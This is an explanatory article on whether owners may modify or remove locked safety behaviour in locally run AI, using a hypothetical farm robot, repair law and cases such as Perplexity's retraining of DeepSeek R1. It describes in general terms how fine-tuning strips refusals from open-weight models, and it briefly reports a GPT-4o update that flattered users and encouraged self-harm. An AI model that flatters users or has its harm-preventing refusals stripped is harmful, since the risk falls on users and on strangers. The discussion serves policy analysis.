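# Owner modification rights and locked safety behavior in locally controlled AI

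## What locally controlled AI and locked safety behavior are

Locally controlled AI is AI whose software and model run on hardware in the owner's possession, so it works without the maker's servers. Examples include a chatbot on a laptop with the network off and a robot that navigates a field with no signal. "Owner" means the person or organization that holds the machine or the copy of the model, regardless of what the software license says about legal ownership.

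Such systems come with safety behavior, which is what they do or refuse to do to prevent harm to the user or to others. Owners can switch some of it off in a menu. A locked safety behavior is one that the maker has tried to prevent the owner from changing. Many of the arguments about these locks come from older disputes over tractors, cars and game consoles, in which buyers wanted to open what they had bought and makers didn't want them to. AI adds a complication because one owner's change to a model can be shared as a file and hurt people who were never near the original machine.

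The AI models that owners can run on their own hardware have improved quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag may be somewhat longer, since developers more often tune small models to particular tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, follows the strongest downloadable model that would run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026 the top score on one composite index rose from 10 to 47, although the hardware barely changed. The largest downloadable models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run.

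### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds examples through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next attempt a little better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months, uses billions or trillions of examples, and gives the model its broad knowledge.

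Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, which changes its weights and so its behavior. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images to make it better at radiology.

Developers teach refusals in much the same way. A refusal is a trained response in which a model declines a request it classes as harmful. People rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make answers the raters approve of more likely. Developers also write prompts designed to get around refusals, then train the model to decline those too. The refusal behavior is spread through the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, rather than held in a separate line of code, and further training can alter any of those weights.

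An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. Most are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general models that others build on) in 2025, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site. The best of them were about four months behind the best closed models on average in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

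A model can be locally controlled without being open-weight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model that runs on a robot's own computer, but Google distributes it only to trusted testers. Someone may well own a machine that contains a model but have no approved way to read or change the weights.

### A copy on a server and a copy in the shed

With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights and the user sends requests over the internet. The company can therefore close accounts, watch for patterns of abuse, screen inputs and outputs, and quickly replace the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could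 not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

A company can therefore publish the weights of a closed model later, but it cannot undo the publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the subject. The paper comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first letting vetted security partners test it, then widening access, and finally publishing the full weights. After that last stage, a developer can slow the spread of a bad model by stopping downloads, and a safer successor can make it obsolete, but neither measure removes or changes the copies people already have.

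The same facts look different from the owner's side. Nobody can withdraw the local copy, change it overnight or read what passes through it.

### A farm robot

Suppose a vegetable grower buys a robot that weeds, sprays and carries crates. The far field has no signal, so its AI model runs on board. The model turns camera images and spoken instructions into movement, and it answers questions. The maker lists four safety features. The robot slows when a person comes near and works only while an attentive operator is watching. It refuses to explain how to make a toxic agent, which a model with enough knowledge of chemistry to advise on pesticides might otherwise be able to do. It also accepts only the maker's parts.

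The machine is invented, but it is close to existing technology. The International Organization for Standardization's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) sets out design principles for partly and fully autonomous farm machinery. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that many robots need to work without a connection, and Google's on-device model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Slowing near people also resembles an existing feature. Google's robot models detect humans who enter the working area and are supposed to stop, though Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system."

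The farm robot has a toxic-agent refusal because it talks. A robot that can discuss blight with the grower needs a language model, which also has general knowledge beyond farming. Google DeepMind's on-device model largely avoids this problem because it produces only movements, never text.

The parts rule has the closest real counterpart. In July 2026 the tractor maker Deere settled a case in which the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, alleged that it had unlawfully monopolized repair of its equipment. The settlement requires Deere to let farmers and independent shops "pair" newly installed electronic parts with a machine, which its dealers could already do. *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (Farm Policy News, 2026) quotes a Deere vice president who welcomed the deal as preserving the company's ability to support productivity, "equipment safety and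 innovation." The robot's maker would say something similar, and would add that a counterfeit brake or a misaligned camera can injure someone. That argument is plausible for brakes and cameras but not for a mudguard, and a rule that covers every part also lets the maker collect money on every repair.

### Four places where a safety behavior can sit

The toxic-agent refusal is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who has the file and can train a model can change it. Tse and colleagues sort people into four tiers: ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made tricks; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors who can match the original developer. The tiers matter less than they seem to, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

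The check for an attentive operator is more likely to be in software around the model. An AI system is usually a model plus other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Filters that screen requests and answers are among these other components. Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, which is true when the model is a file on an ordinary computer. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits them with preventing accidents, stopping unsophisticated misuse and giving product developers a safeguard to build in. The robot's owner may face an extra obstacle, since the maker can prevent anyone else from writing to the machine's storage, in which case the strength of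 the software check depends on the hardware.

Hardware is the third place where safety behavior can be locked. A motor controller can cap a robot's speed regardless of the model's commands, and a chip can block software that lacks the maker's cryptographic signature. Changing either requires physical access to the machine, the right tools and sometimes a secret key that only the maker holds. Google DeepMind recommends that robot builders use several layers: a reasoning model to judge whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Researchers are also working on encrypted weights that a machine can use only after an authorized decryption step. According to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated this for the largest models.

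Finally, a behavior can run on a remote service. The robot might send a new part's serial number to the maker and wait for approval, or it might rely on a larger model elsewhere. Google's reasoning model, which can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, is available through Google's online platforms. A robot that reached the model only that way would need a connection for the safe stop to work. Only the service's operator can change what the service does, and it can do so without asking the owner.

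The grower who owns the robot can disconnect it from the maker's server. If the robot keeps working without the server's check, the lock has failed. If it stops, the grower can use it only as long as the maker allows, so it is no longer fully locally controlled. Makers can reduce this conflict by requiring the server for only some functions, such as approving parts, and letting the rest run offline.

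The same behavior can be built into several of these places at once. The robot may slow near people because its model was trained to, because a separate program monitors the camera feeds, and because the motor controller enforces a limit. An owner who retrains the model removes only the first of these safeguards.

### Repair, configuration, modification and inspection

Repair means returning a product to the condition in which it was sold or certified, as when the grower replaces a cracked camera with an equivalent one. Configuration means choosing among settings the maker provides, such as whether the robot slows five or eight meters from a person. Modification means making the product do something it was not sold or certified to do. Inspection means examining the product without changing it. The owner, or a researcher or insurer with permission, might read the logs and fault codes, examine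 the weights, or test how the robot reacts to a child-sized dummy.

These are differences of purpose, but a lock controls access and usually cannot detect purpose. To fit the new camera, the grower may need to reprogram the robot to recognize it, and the same ability to reprogram could turn off the slowing. If a maker blocks all writing to the machine, it blocks repair along with modification. Opening everything to allow repair also opens the safety behavior to change, unless the maker has designed the machine to keep the two separate.

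Owners may also modify a model for reasons unrelated to safety. A grower might fine-tune the robot's model on photographs of an unusual local squash to help it pick them. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally erode a model's refusals, so the grower could make the robot less careful without knowing it.

### Tamper resistance is a cost

In practice, any locked safety behavior can be removed. Its tamper resistance is how much money, time, skill and lost performance it takes to remove it. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo any open-weight model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defense can at best make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous."

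Lost performance is the least obvious of the four drawbacks. If removing the refusal also made the robot's model worse at recognizing weeds, many owners would leave the refusal in place, even if removing it required few resources.

A lock's effectiveness also depends on how many people have to do the work of defeating it. Once one person removes a refusal from an open-weight model, others can download the altered copy with almost no effort. A speed limit in a sealed motor controller generally has to be defeated on each machine, with a screwdriver and some risk of ruining the controller. A modest hardware lock is therefore more effective across a thousand farms than its difficulty on one farm would suggest. This advantage shrinks if every unit shares a flaw and somebody publishes it.

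Whether getting around a lock takes too much effort depends on what the person stands to gain. A grower whose sensor fails during harvest week will work hard to get around the parts rule. The operator check is a daily annoyance, and removing it is worth perhaps an evening's work. Someone seeking a toxic agent may find it easier to use a different model than to alter the robot's.

### Can it be locked, and should it be?

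Whether a behavior can be locked is a technical question, answered by estimating how much effort it would take to remove the behavior. Whether it should be locked depends on who would be hurt without it, how badly, and what the owner loses by keeping it. People easily confuse the two questions. A maker who has found an easy way to lock something is tempted to describe the lock as a safety need, and a critic who has seen a lock broken may want to conclude that nobody should have wanted it.

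Of the robot's four restrictions, the parts rule is probably the easiest to enforce, with a chip in each component and a server to approve it, but it has the weakest safety justification. The case for preventing the owner from removing the toxic-agent refusal is much stronger, because the people at risk are strangers who have no say in what the grower does with the machine. But that refusal is in the model's weights, and if the maker built the robot on an open-weight model, an unlocked copy may already be available for download.

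## The case for the owner's right to modify

People who think locks burden owners too much argue from property, autonomy, competence and oversight, but these arguments don't all support the same right. A good reason to let someone fix a tractor may not justify letting them retrain its AI model, nor may a good reason to let them read software justify letting them rewrite it.

### Property

The property argument is that the vegetable grower bought the robot and therefore owns it, and owners may alter what they own. The software that slows the robot near people is part of the robot, so the grower may alter that too.

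Aaron Perzanowski, a law professor at the University of Michigan, sees the repair movement as a response to the erosion of this kind of ownership. In Communications of the ACM's *Fighting for the Right to Repair*, he describes companies that use software to prevent resale, limit functions or sell subscriptions to features already built into the product. Arena Magazine's *The Right to Machines' Souls* gives examples. In 2016 an HP update stopped many third-party ink cartridges from working in printers people already owned. A farmer and repair advocate complained that after an independent mechanic replaced a tractor's transmission, Deere charged $230, plus $130 an hour, for a technician to plug in a connector and authorize the part.

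Makers usually reply that the buyer owns the hardware and only licenses the software. Copyright law often supports them, but that doesn't settle whether a maker should be able to impose its own terms on a buyer who could not negotiate them. The reply also fails when the license permits changes, as the licenses of many open-weight models do.

A more serious objection is that ownership has never included the right to use a thing in every possible way. A car's owner, for example, may not drive it on public roads without working brakes. Defenders of modification can answer that legislatures set such limits in public and apply them to everyone, whereas a company that sets a software lock may profit from it. This answers the objection well for the robot's parts rule, but poorly for a lock that enforces a legal limit, such as a speed cap required by safety law.

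Even if the property argument succeeds, it may not help the owner much in practice. In 1913, the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished between being free to do something and having a claim on someone else's help. If the grower is free to alter the robot, nobody may punish the attempt, but the maker need not hand over keys or manuals, or design a robot that can be opened. Arena Magazine illustrates the makers' side with Apple's AirPods, which the repair company iFixit rates zero out of ten for repairability. Some customers may prefer tiny sealed earphones to larger ones with a replaceable battery. Repair laws are controversial largely because they go beyond protecting the owner's freedom and require the manufacturer to help.

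### What repair laws grant

The EU's main repair law is Directive 2024/1799, *Common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024). It requires manufacturers to repair certain products when a consumer asks, free or for a reasonable price, even after the seller's liability has ended. They may not refuse because someone else worked on the product earlier. They also may not use contracts, hardware or software to impede repair unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it. Protecting intellectual property is one such factor, which leaves manufacturers considerable room to argue that a restriction is justified.

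The duty to repair covers a limited list of products. Right to Repair Europe's *The Right to Repair Directive* (2026) lists washing machines, refrigerators, phones, tablets and servers, among others, but no cars, tractors or robots. The duty therefore covers a phone that runs a small AI model but not the grower's robot. The robot would also be excluded because it is a business purchase and the Directive protects consumers.

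Member states had to apply the Directive from 31 July 2026. The day before the deadline, only a few had told the European Commission that their national laws were complete. Germany's law had taken effect on 23 July, according to Pinsent Masons' *Manufacturers face extra repair requirements as new legislation takes effect* (2026).

In the United States, most right-to-repair laws come from the states. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists 13 states with repair laws as of July 2026. Nine cover consumer electronics, four cover wheelchairs or other mobility devices, and Maine and Massachusetts cover cars. Only Colorado covers farm equipment. Most of these laws require makers to give owners and independent shops documentation, parts and tools on fair terms.

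Oregon and Washington also restrict parts pairing, the use of software to tie a component to a particular machine. Washington's electronics law forbids makers from using pairing to block a working replacement part, reduce the product's functions or show a misleading warning that the owner can't immediately dismiss. The robot's parts rule would probably break this law if Washington didn't exempt farm equipment.

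Some state laws contain exceptions that could matter a great deal for AI. Kansas protects trade secrets and source code, and a maker would probably argue that a model's weights deserve the same protection. Texas also protects trade secrets, but a maker can't withhold information needed for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. Both states let makers refund or replace a product instead of supplying repair materials. That may be fine for a refrigerator, but someone who has spent months tuning the model on a device would lose that work if the maker sent a new one.

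Congress has not passed a general repair law. In May 2026 a House committee advanced the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes a reduced version of an earlier bill, the REPAIR Act. The committee's bill would turn the car industry's voluntary agreements on repair information into law and let the FTC enforce them. The REPAIR Act itself would go further and require makers to open up vehicle-generated repair data, tools and software (Hong, 2026, *‘Right to repair’ is coming to cars*).

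### Safety claims and the Deere case

Manufacturers often defend repair restrictions as safety measures. The FTC examined those defenses in *Nixing the Fix*, its 2021 report to Congress. Companies had told the agency that untrained people might, for example, puncture a lithium-ion battery and start a fire. The agency agreed that such batteries can be dangerous but found "scant evidence" for the companies' justifications. In particular, the companies had not supported the claim that independent repairers take less care than authorized ones.

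The report showed that companies had restricted repair without producing the evidence one would expect them to have. The EU has taken a similar view of unsupported claims. According to a recital in its repair Directive, falsely telling consumers that independent repair creates safety risks could be an unfair commercial practice. The report did not measure injury rates at independent and authorized shops, so it did not show that the two are equally safe. It also dealt with repair, and a finding about replacing batteries is weak evidence about retraining a robot to ignore bystanders.

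The FTC's case against Deere challenged repair restrictions in court but settled before any ruling on the merits. The agency sued in January 2025 over repair software that Deere supplied in full only to its dealers, and five states eventually joined the suit. The July 2026 settlement lasts ten years and covers more than parts pairing, requiring Deere to give farmers and independent shops repair resources equivalent to those its dealers have. The FTC says the capabilities Deere must share include reading and clearing fault codes and restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown.

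The agreement's terms are meant to prevent Deere from complying in name only. Deere's prices must take into account what farmers and independent shops can afford (Ferguson, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). When more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have a new repair tool, farmers must get it too. Deere has until December 31, 2026 to release the remaining capabilities, and it must report on its compliance every 60 days during the rollout. Earlier voluntary agreements had few or no enforcement mechanisms, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*.

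Deere also agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million to settle a class action by farmers. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an estimate that the farmers would recover 26% to 53% of what they had been overcharged, compared with 5% to 15% in a typical case. The court gave preliminary approval in May, and a class member's objection was still pending in late July. Deere did not admit wrongdoing.

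Few farmers seem to be using the software so far. Deere reported about a thousand daily users a year after launching its repair service. That may reflect missing capabilities or poor publicity, but it also suggests that many owners don't want to do the work themselves and that a right to repair would mainly let them choose their mechanic.

### Why a right to repair is not a right to modify

The EU's repair Directive takes its definition of repair from the ecodesign regulation that the European Union (2024) adopted the same year. The regulation defines repair as returning a defective product to a condition in which it fulfills its intended purpose. It defines "upgrading" separately, as improving a product's functionality, performance, capacity, safety or appearance. The Directive requires manufacturers to make repairs but does not require them to help with upgrades.

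Under this definition, the robot's cracked camera is a defect, but its refusal to explain how to make a toxic agent and its slowing near people are not, because the maker intended both. This is true even if the slowing is irritating at harvest time. The case is harder if a robot sold partly as a pesticide adviser refuses to discuss a legal pesticide. The grower could reasonably call that a defect, but the natural remedy would be a corrected model from the maker. The grower would still have no right to remove the refusals altogether.

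Colorado's farm law is more explicit about this limit. Under Section 6-1-1504 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, the repair law does not authorize owners or independent shops to deactivate a safety notification system, "except as necessary to provide services." A mechanic can therefore silence an alarm to work on the machine. The same exception applies to settings that would put the equipment out of compliance with safety or emissions law. Any penalties for modification come from other laws, but no one can use the repair statute as permission.

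Deere has also relied on this distinction. iFixit's *John Deere Has Been Violating the Clean Air Act by Restricting Repair* quotes the company as saying that a "right to modify" emissions controls "would create significant environmental and safety risks to operators and bystanders." The concern is legitimate, since some owners do tamper with emissions controls. But Deere was responding to people who had asked for repair tools, most of whom wanted a working tractor. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on the "freedom to fix" has since directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to clarify which emissions repairs are allowed.

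Someone who wants to modify a machine therefore needs a legal basis other than repair.

### The right to compute and the freedom to change software

One possible basis for this right is a state "right to compute" law. Montana enacted the first in the United States in April 2025. Under the act, government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This demanding test is close to the one US courts apply to limits on fundamental rights. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed similar measures.

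The Montana act would make it hard for the state to ban residents from fine-tuning a model at home. It would not help the grower against the robot's maker, because it restricts the government and leaves private companies free to lock what they sell. It also covers only lawful purposes. The same act requires a risk management policy when an AI system controls critical infrastructure, so even its supporters accepted some safety duties.

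The free-software movement has defended a right to modify software since the 1980s. The Free Software Foundation, which Richard Stallman founded in 1985, defines free software by four freedoms: users may run a program for any purpose, study and change it, share copies, and share their changed versions. The definition makes no exception for safety features. Changing a program requires its source code, the human-readable form in which programmers write it, so a developer who withholds the code has not given users the freedom to change the program.

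The TiVo video recorder exposed a gap in these freedoms. It ran Linux, an operating system core licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), and TiVo published the source code as the license required. But the hardware checked for a cryptographic signature and would not run an altered version, so owners could change the program but not use their version on the machine they had bought.

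The Free Software Foundation responded in 2007 with version 3 of the license, known as GPLv3. A company that puts GPLv3 software in a consumer product must also provide whatever information or keys the owner needs to install a modified version. The rule doesn't cover products sold only for business use, or devices whose software nobody, not even the maker, can replace. Network operators may also refuse access to a modified device that harms the network's operation.

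Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected this approach and kept Linux under version 2. He believes a software license should ask for improvements to the code in return, not dictate how companies build hardware, and that customers who dislike locked hardware can buy something else. Stallman's side could answer that there may be nothing else to buy, and that freedom to edit a file is a poor substitute for control of the machine. The same disagreement applies to AI on robots, because many open-weight models come with permissive licenses that don't prohibit locked hardware. A robot maker could therefore use a model that anyone can retrain on their own computer, but prevent owners from loading the retrained model onto the robot.

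The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended these ideas to AI in October 2024. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be able to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, expressly including modifying it to change its output. Developers must provide the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to release all the data, though critics wanted this required because it is hard to study or correct what a model has learned if the training data is unavailable.

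Owners can fine-tune an open-weight model whether or not it meets this definition. The definition also creates no legal duty. It sets out what developers must release to use the label, and a company that prefers a locked model can call it something else.

### Autonomy

The autonomy argument starts from the principle that adults may take risks with their own bodies and money. Some safety behaviors protect only the person using the machine. A maker that locks one of these overrides an adult's decision about their own life, so the adult should be able to switch the behavior off, whether or not they own the machine.

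John Stuart Mill gave the classic defense of this view in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that the only good reason to coerce an adult is to prevent harm to others. Someone using a local chatbot, for example, may want a frank answer about fasting, a risky climb or an illegal drug they have already decided to take. A refusal that pushes them toward a worse source doesn't even make them safer.

One objection is that people often don't know what risk they are accepting. A grower who trains the robot on squash photographs and accidentally weakens its refusals has not consented to that. In a similar case, Mill argued that someone may hold back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, but that people should let him cross if he understands the danger and still wants to. Mill made exceptions for children and for people too agitated to think clearly.

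A person in a suicidal crisis may want to remove a chatbot safeguard that they would want to keep a week later. This is a reason to require a warning and a delay before some changes. It is a weaker reason for a permanent lock, which also binds an owner who has thought about the change for a year.

The autonomy argument also applies narrowly, because few machines endanger only their owners. Driving automation is a clear example. Changing Lanes (2025), a transport newsletter, argues that owners should have no general right to repair or modify automated driving or driver-assistance systems. These systems depend on cameras, radar, software and steering controls that technicians have calibrated together. A slightly misaligned sensor may work in ordinary conditions but fail weeks later in unusual ones. The car may then make a wrong move at full speed and hit someone who never agreed to the repair.

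The newsletter argues against a monopoly for makers, though, and recommends licensing independent technicians, as aviation does, and giving them standard diagnostic tools. After a critical repair, the car would stay in a safe mode until it passed a set of tests. Owners could do the work only if they were certified.

Danger to strangers alone can't justify the exemption for driving automation, because owners in many places may replace their own brake pads, and a bad brake job can also kill a pedestrian. Driving automation may differ, if at all, because its faults are harder to notice. But if tests can reliably detect a certified technician's mistake, they should detect an owner's mistake too, which makes it less clear why the owner needs a certificate. The best reason to require one is probably that tests detect only the faults their designers expected, so training still adds some protection.

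This reasoning is stronger against modification than against repair. A test can check whether a repaired camera meets its specification. Retraining the driving model changes how the car drives, and the old tests may not cover the mistakes the new model makes.

### Competence

Makers design for many customers and a limited set of uses. Some users understand their own needs better than the maker does, and a few have the skill to meet those needs. If these skilled users are not allowed to change the product, their needs and those of others like them go unmet. According to the competence argument, a lock can therefore make people less safe.

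People with type 1 diabetes have provided the best evidence for the owner's right to modify. Their bodies make little or no insulin, so they must take it themselves, and both too much and too little are dangerous. By the mid-2010s many wore a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but the pump generally did not use the sensor's readings to adjust the dose. Patients and their relatives wrote software to connect the two. Early versions relied on older pumps that accepted radio commands from other devices, which was also a security flaw.

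*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) reports CREATE, a randomized trial of such a system in New Zealand. For 24 weeks, 44 of the 97 children and adults in the trial used an open-source algorithm on a phone that adjusted their pump automatically. The other 53 used a pump and a sensor without automatic adjustment. The main outcome was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the final two weeks.

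Time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

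The trial is strong evidence that users can build a medical system that works, but it doesn't show that any owner's changes to an insulin pump would be safe. The researchers tested one version of the software, with medical supervision and a suitable pump, and did not compare it with a commercial automated system. A trial of this size could also miss rare accidents. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients about unauthorized combinations of devices after one person received repeated excessive doses of insulin because an unauthorized algorithm had converted the sensor's signal into falsely high glucose readings.

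The FDA has since brought some of this work into its normal system. In January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that grew out of a patient-built project, about two years after the nonprofit Tidepool applied. In March 2024 it cleared the twiist pump, which uses Tidepool's algorithm. These clearances apply to particular versions, so a patient who edits the code is again using software the FDA has not reviewed.

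The patient community also added restrictions, even though it had good reason to dislike locks. AndroidAPS, the app that the CREATE researchers adapted, has built-in dose limits and makes new users complete a series of learning steps before it will adjust insulin automatically. But users wrote these restrictions for their own protection and published the code, and a determined person can change it.

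Skilled owners can also help when a maker disappears. The carmaker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, less than a year after it began delivering its Ocean SUV. Hong describes how owners formed an association, hired experts to reverse-engineer the software, negotiated access to Fisker's systems and arranged supplies of parts. The association has also provided new features. If Fisker had locked the cars so well that nobody else could maintain them, the owners might have been left with cars that no longer worked.

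One worry is that people hear about the successful tinkerers and not the others. For every patient who writes a good dosing algorithm, there may be many who would write a bad one, and a general right to modify includes them all, even the overconfident, who don't screen themselves out. Defenders can reply that a few competent people are enough, since everyone else can use their tested work. This is a good reply for insulin software, where a bad version usually harms the person who installs it. It is less reassuring for models whose safety behavior protects other people, because a skilled person's harmful version spreads as easily as a useful one.

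### Oversight

Makers sometimes misbehave, and software can hide the misconduct for years if nobody outside the company is allowed to examine the code. Owners should therefore be able to inspect it.

Volkswagen is the standard example. Starting with the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation, the software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road, the software made them less effective, and the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog.

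Road tests led to the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel vehicles on real roads with portable equipment. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly met the limit. California's air regulator investigated, and Volkswagen offered a software update that did not solve the problem. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said about 11 million worldwide had the software.

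The Volkswagen emissions case supports a right to inspect much more than a right to modify. Researchers caught the company by measuring the pollution from the exhaust pipe, without needing to modify a car or read its code. They did need permission to test the product under conditions the maker had not chosen, and a regulator that could keep new models off the market. An owner with full control of the software could have restored the emissions controls, but might have preferred the better performance that came from weakening them.

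Still, inspection and modification are hard to separate completely. In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) later examined 926 versions of the cars' engine software and found a defeat device in 406 of them. They relied partly on technical documents that had circulated among people who tune cars. Without people modifying engines, outsiders would have known less about how the engines worked.

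With AI, whether inspection can be separated from modification depends on the machine. On an ordinary computer, anyone who can read all of a model's weights can also retrain and run a copy, so allowing full inspection also allows modification. The robot's maker, however, could let the grower or an independent laboratory read the weights and test the model while the hardware continues to reject altered software. That would address most of the concern about hidden misconduct while keeping the lock.

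However, inspection is not always enough. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The model avoided questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the Chinese government's position. Users could easily discover this by asking, but discovering it did not get them an answer.

In February 2025 the US company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. The company's experts had identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 questions and reported that it answered them without the censorship, while its scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed about the same.

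The political refusals served a government's interest in controlling information and protected neither users nor bystanders. DeepSeek's users in other countries had no say in them. Modifying the model let those users remove the refusals, which inspecting it could not do. They could also have switched models, but R1 was then among the strongest models anyone could download, so switching would probably have meant using a weaker one.

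R1 1776 also shows why owners should check a modified model, even when they approve of its purpose. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for topics it would not discuss. The full-precision copy showed few refusals in line with Chinese government positions, but some returned in a compressed copy, the kind people use to run a large model on modest hardware.

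## The case for locks, and whom a safety behavior protects

R1 1776 was an improvement for people who wanted straight answers about Chinese politics, and a lock on the original model would have prevented it. Anyone who wants to lock a safety behavior has to justify a restriction on every owner, including those who would have changed the product for the better or left it alone. The argument for a lock needs five premises:

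1. The behavior prevents serious harm to people who did not consent to the risk.
2. Enough owners would remove it if they could.
3. The lock stops the owners who would cause the harm.
4. No milder measure would do.
5. The lock's costs are acceptable.

The argument fails if any of these is false. The robot's parts rule fails the first one when applied to mudguards. Slowing near people clearly prevents serious harm to others, but locking that behavior would still be unjustified if hardly any growers wanted to switch it off, or if a warning light worked as well. Makers tend to argue at length that the harm is serious and assume the rest is true.

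### The owner, people nearby and the public

Some safety behaviors mainly protect the owner. Suppose the farm robot won't move while the grower is riding on its crate platform. A grower who disables that feature is mostly risking their own safety, so the autonomy argument applies fully.

Other behaviors protect people near the machine, such as farm workers, passengers or a child who wanders into the field. Some of these people have a little control over the risk. A worker can see the robot, learn how it moves and keep away from it, and can sue if it hits someone. But a worker who needs the job can hardly be said to have agreed to work near an altered robot, and the child hasn't agreed to the risk at all.

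The toxic-agent refusal protects the public. Potential victims don't know the machine exists, so they can't avoid it. They may never be able to trace the harm to the machine's owner, which makes lawsuits a poor remedy. For equally serious harms, the case for a lock is therefore weakest when the behavior protects the owner and strongest when it protects the public.

Many behaviors protect more than one group. A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it, but it also keeps a driver behind the wheel in a skid and stops a passenger from being thrown into someone else. Distinguishing the three groups is still useful, because a maker who says that a lock protects "people" should be able to say which groups it protects.

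### Where US law draws the line

US vehicle law already treats these groups differently. *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023), section 30122 of title 49 of the United States Code, prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a vehicle has in order to meet a federal safety standard. A garage may switch the equipment off for testing or repair if it reasonably believes that nobody will otherwise use the vehicle while it is off. The section does not list owners, so a driver can disconnect the airbag in their own car without violating it, although a mechanic paid to do the same job would violate it.

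The Clean Air Act, as quoted in the EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), prohibits "any person" from knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's emissions controls after the vehicle is sold. The ban on tampering after sale covered only businesses until 1990, when Congress extended it to individuals.

The two laws roughly follow the line between private and public risk, since an airbag protects the people in the car and an emissions control protects everyone who breathes the air. Brakes are an exception because they also protect pedestrians, yet section 30122 lets owners disable their own brakes and leaves it to state law to keep the car off the road. Congress may also have had practical reasons for not regulating what owners do in home garages.

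A rule that binds only businesses can still prevent many removals, because most owners would have to pay someone to do the work. It prevents far fewer when the owner can remove a behavior by downloading a file.

### The seat-belt interlock

In August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring an ignition interlock in new cars that lacked airbags or other automatic restraints. The car would start only if the driver was in the seat and had latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. A warning also sounded if someone unbuckled during the trip. Drivers had defeated earlier reminders by leaving the belt buckled behind them or knotting it. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the interlock was meant to prevent both.

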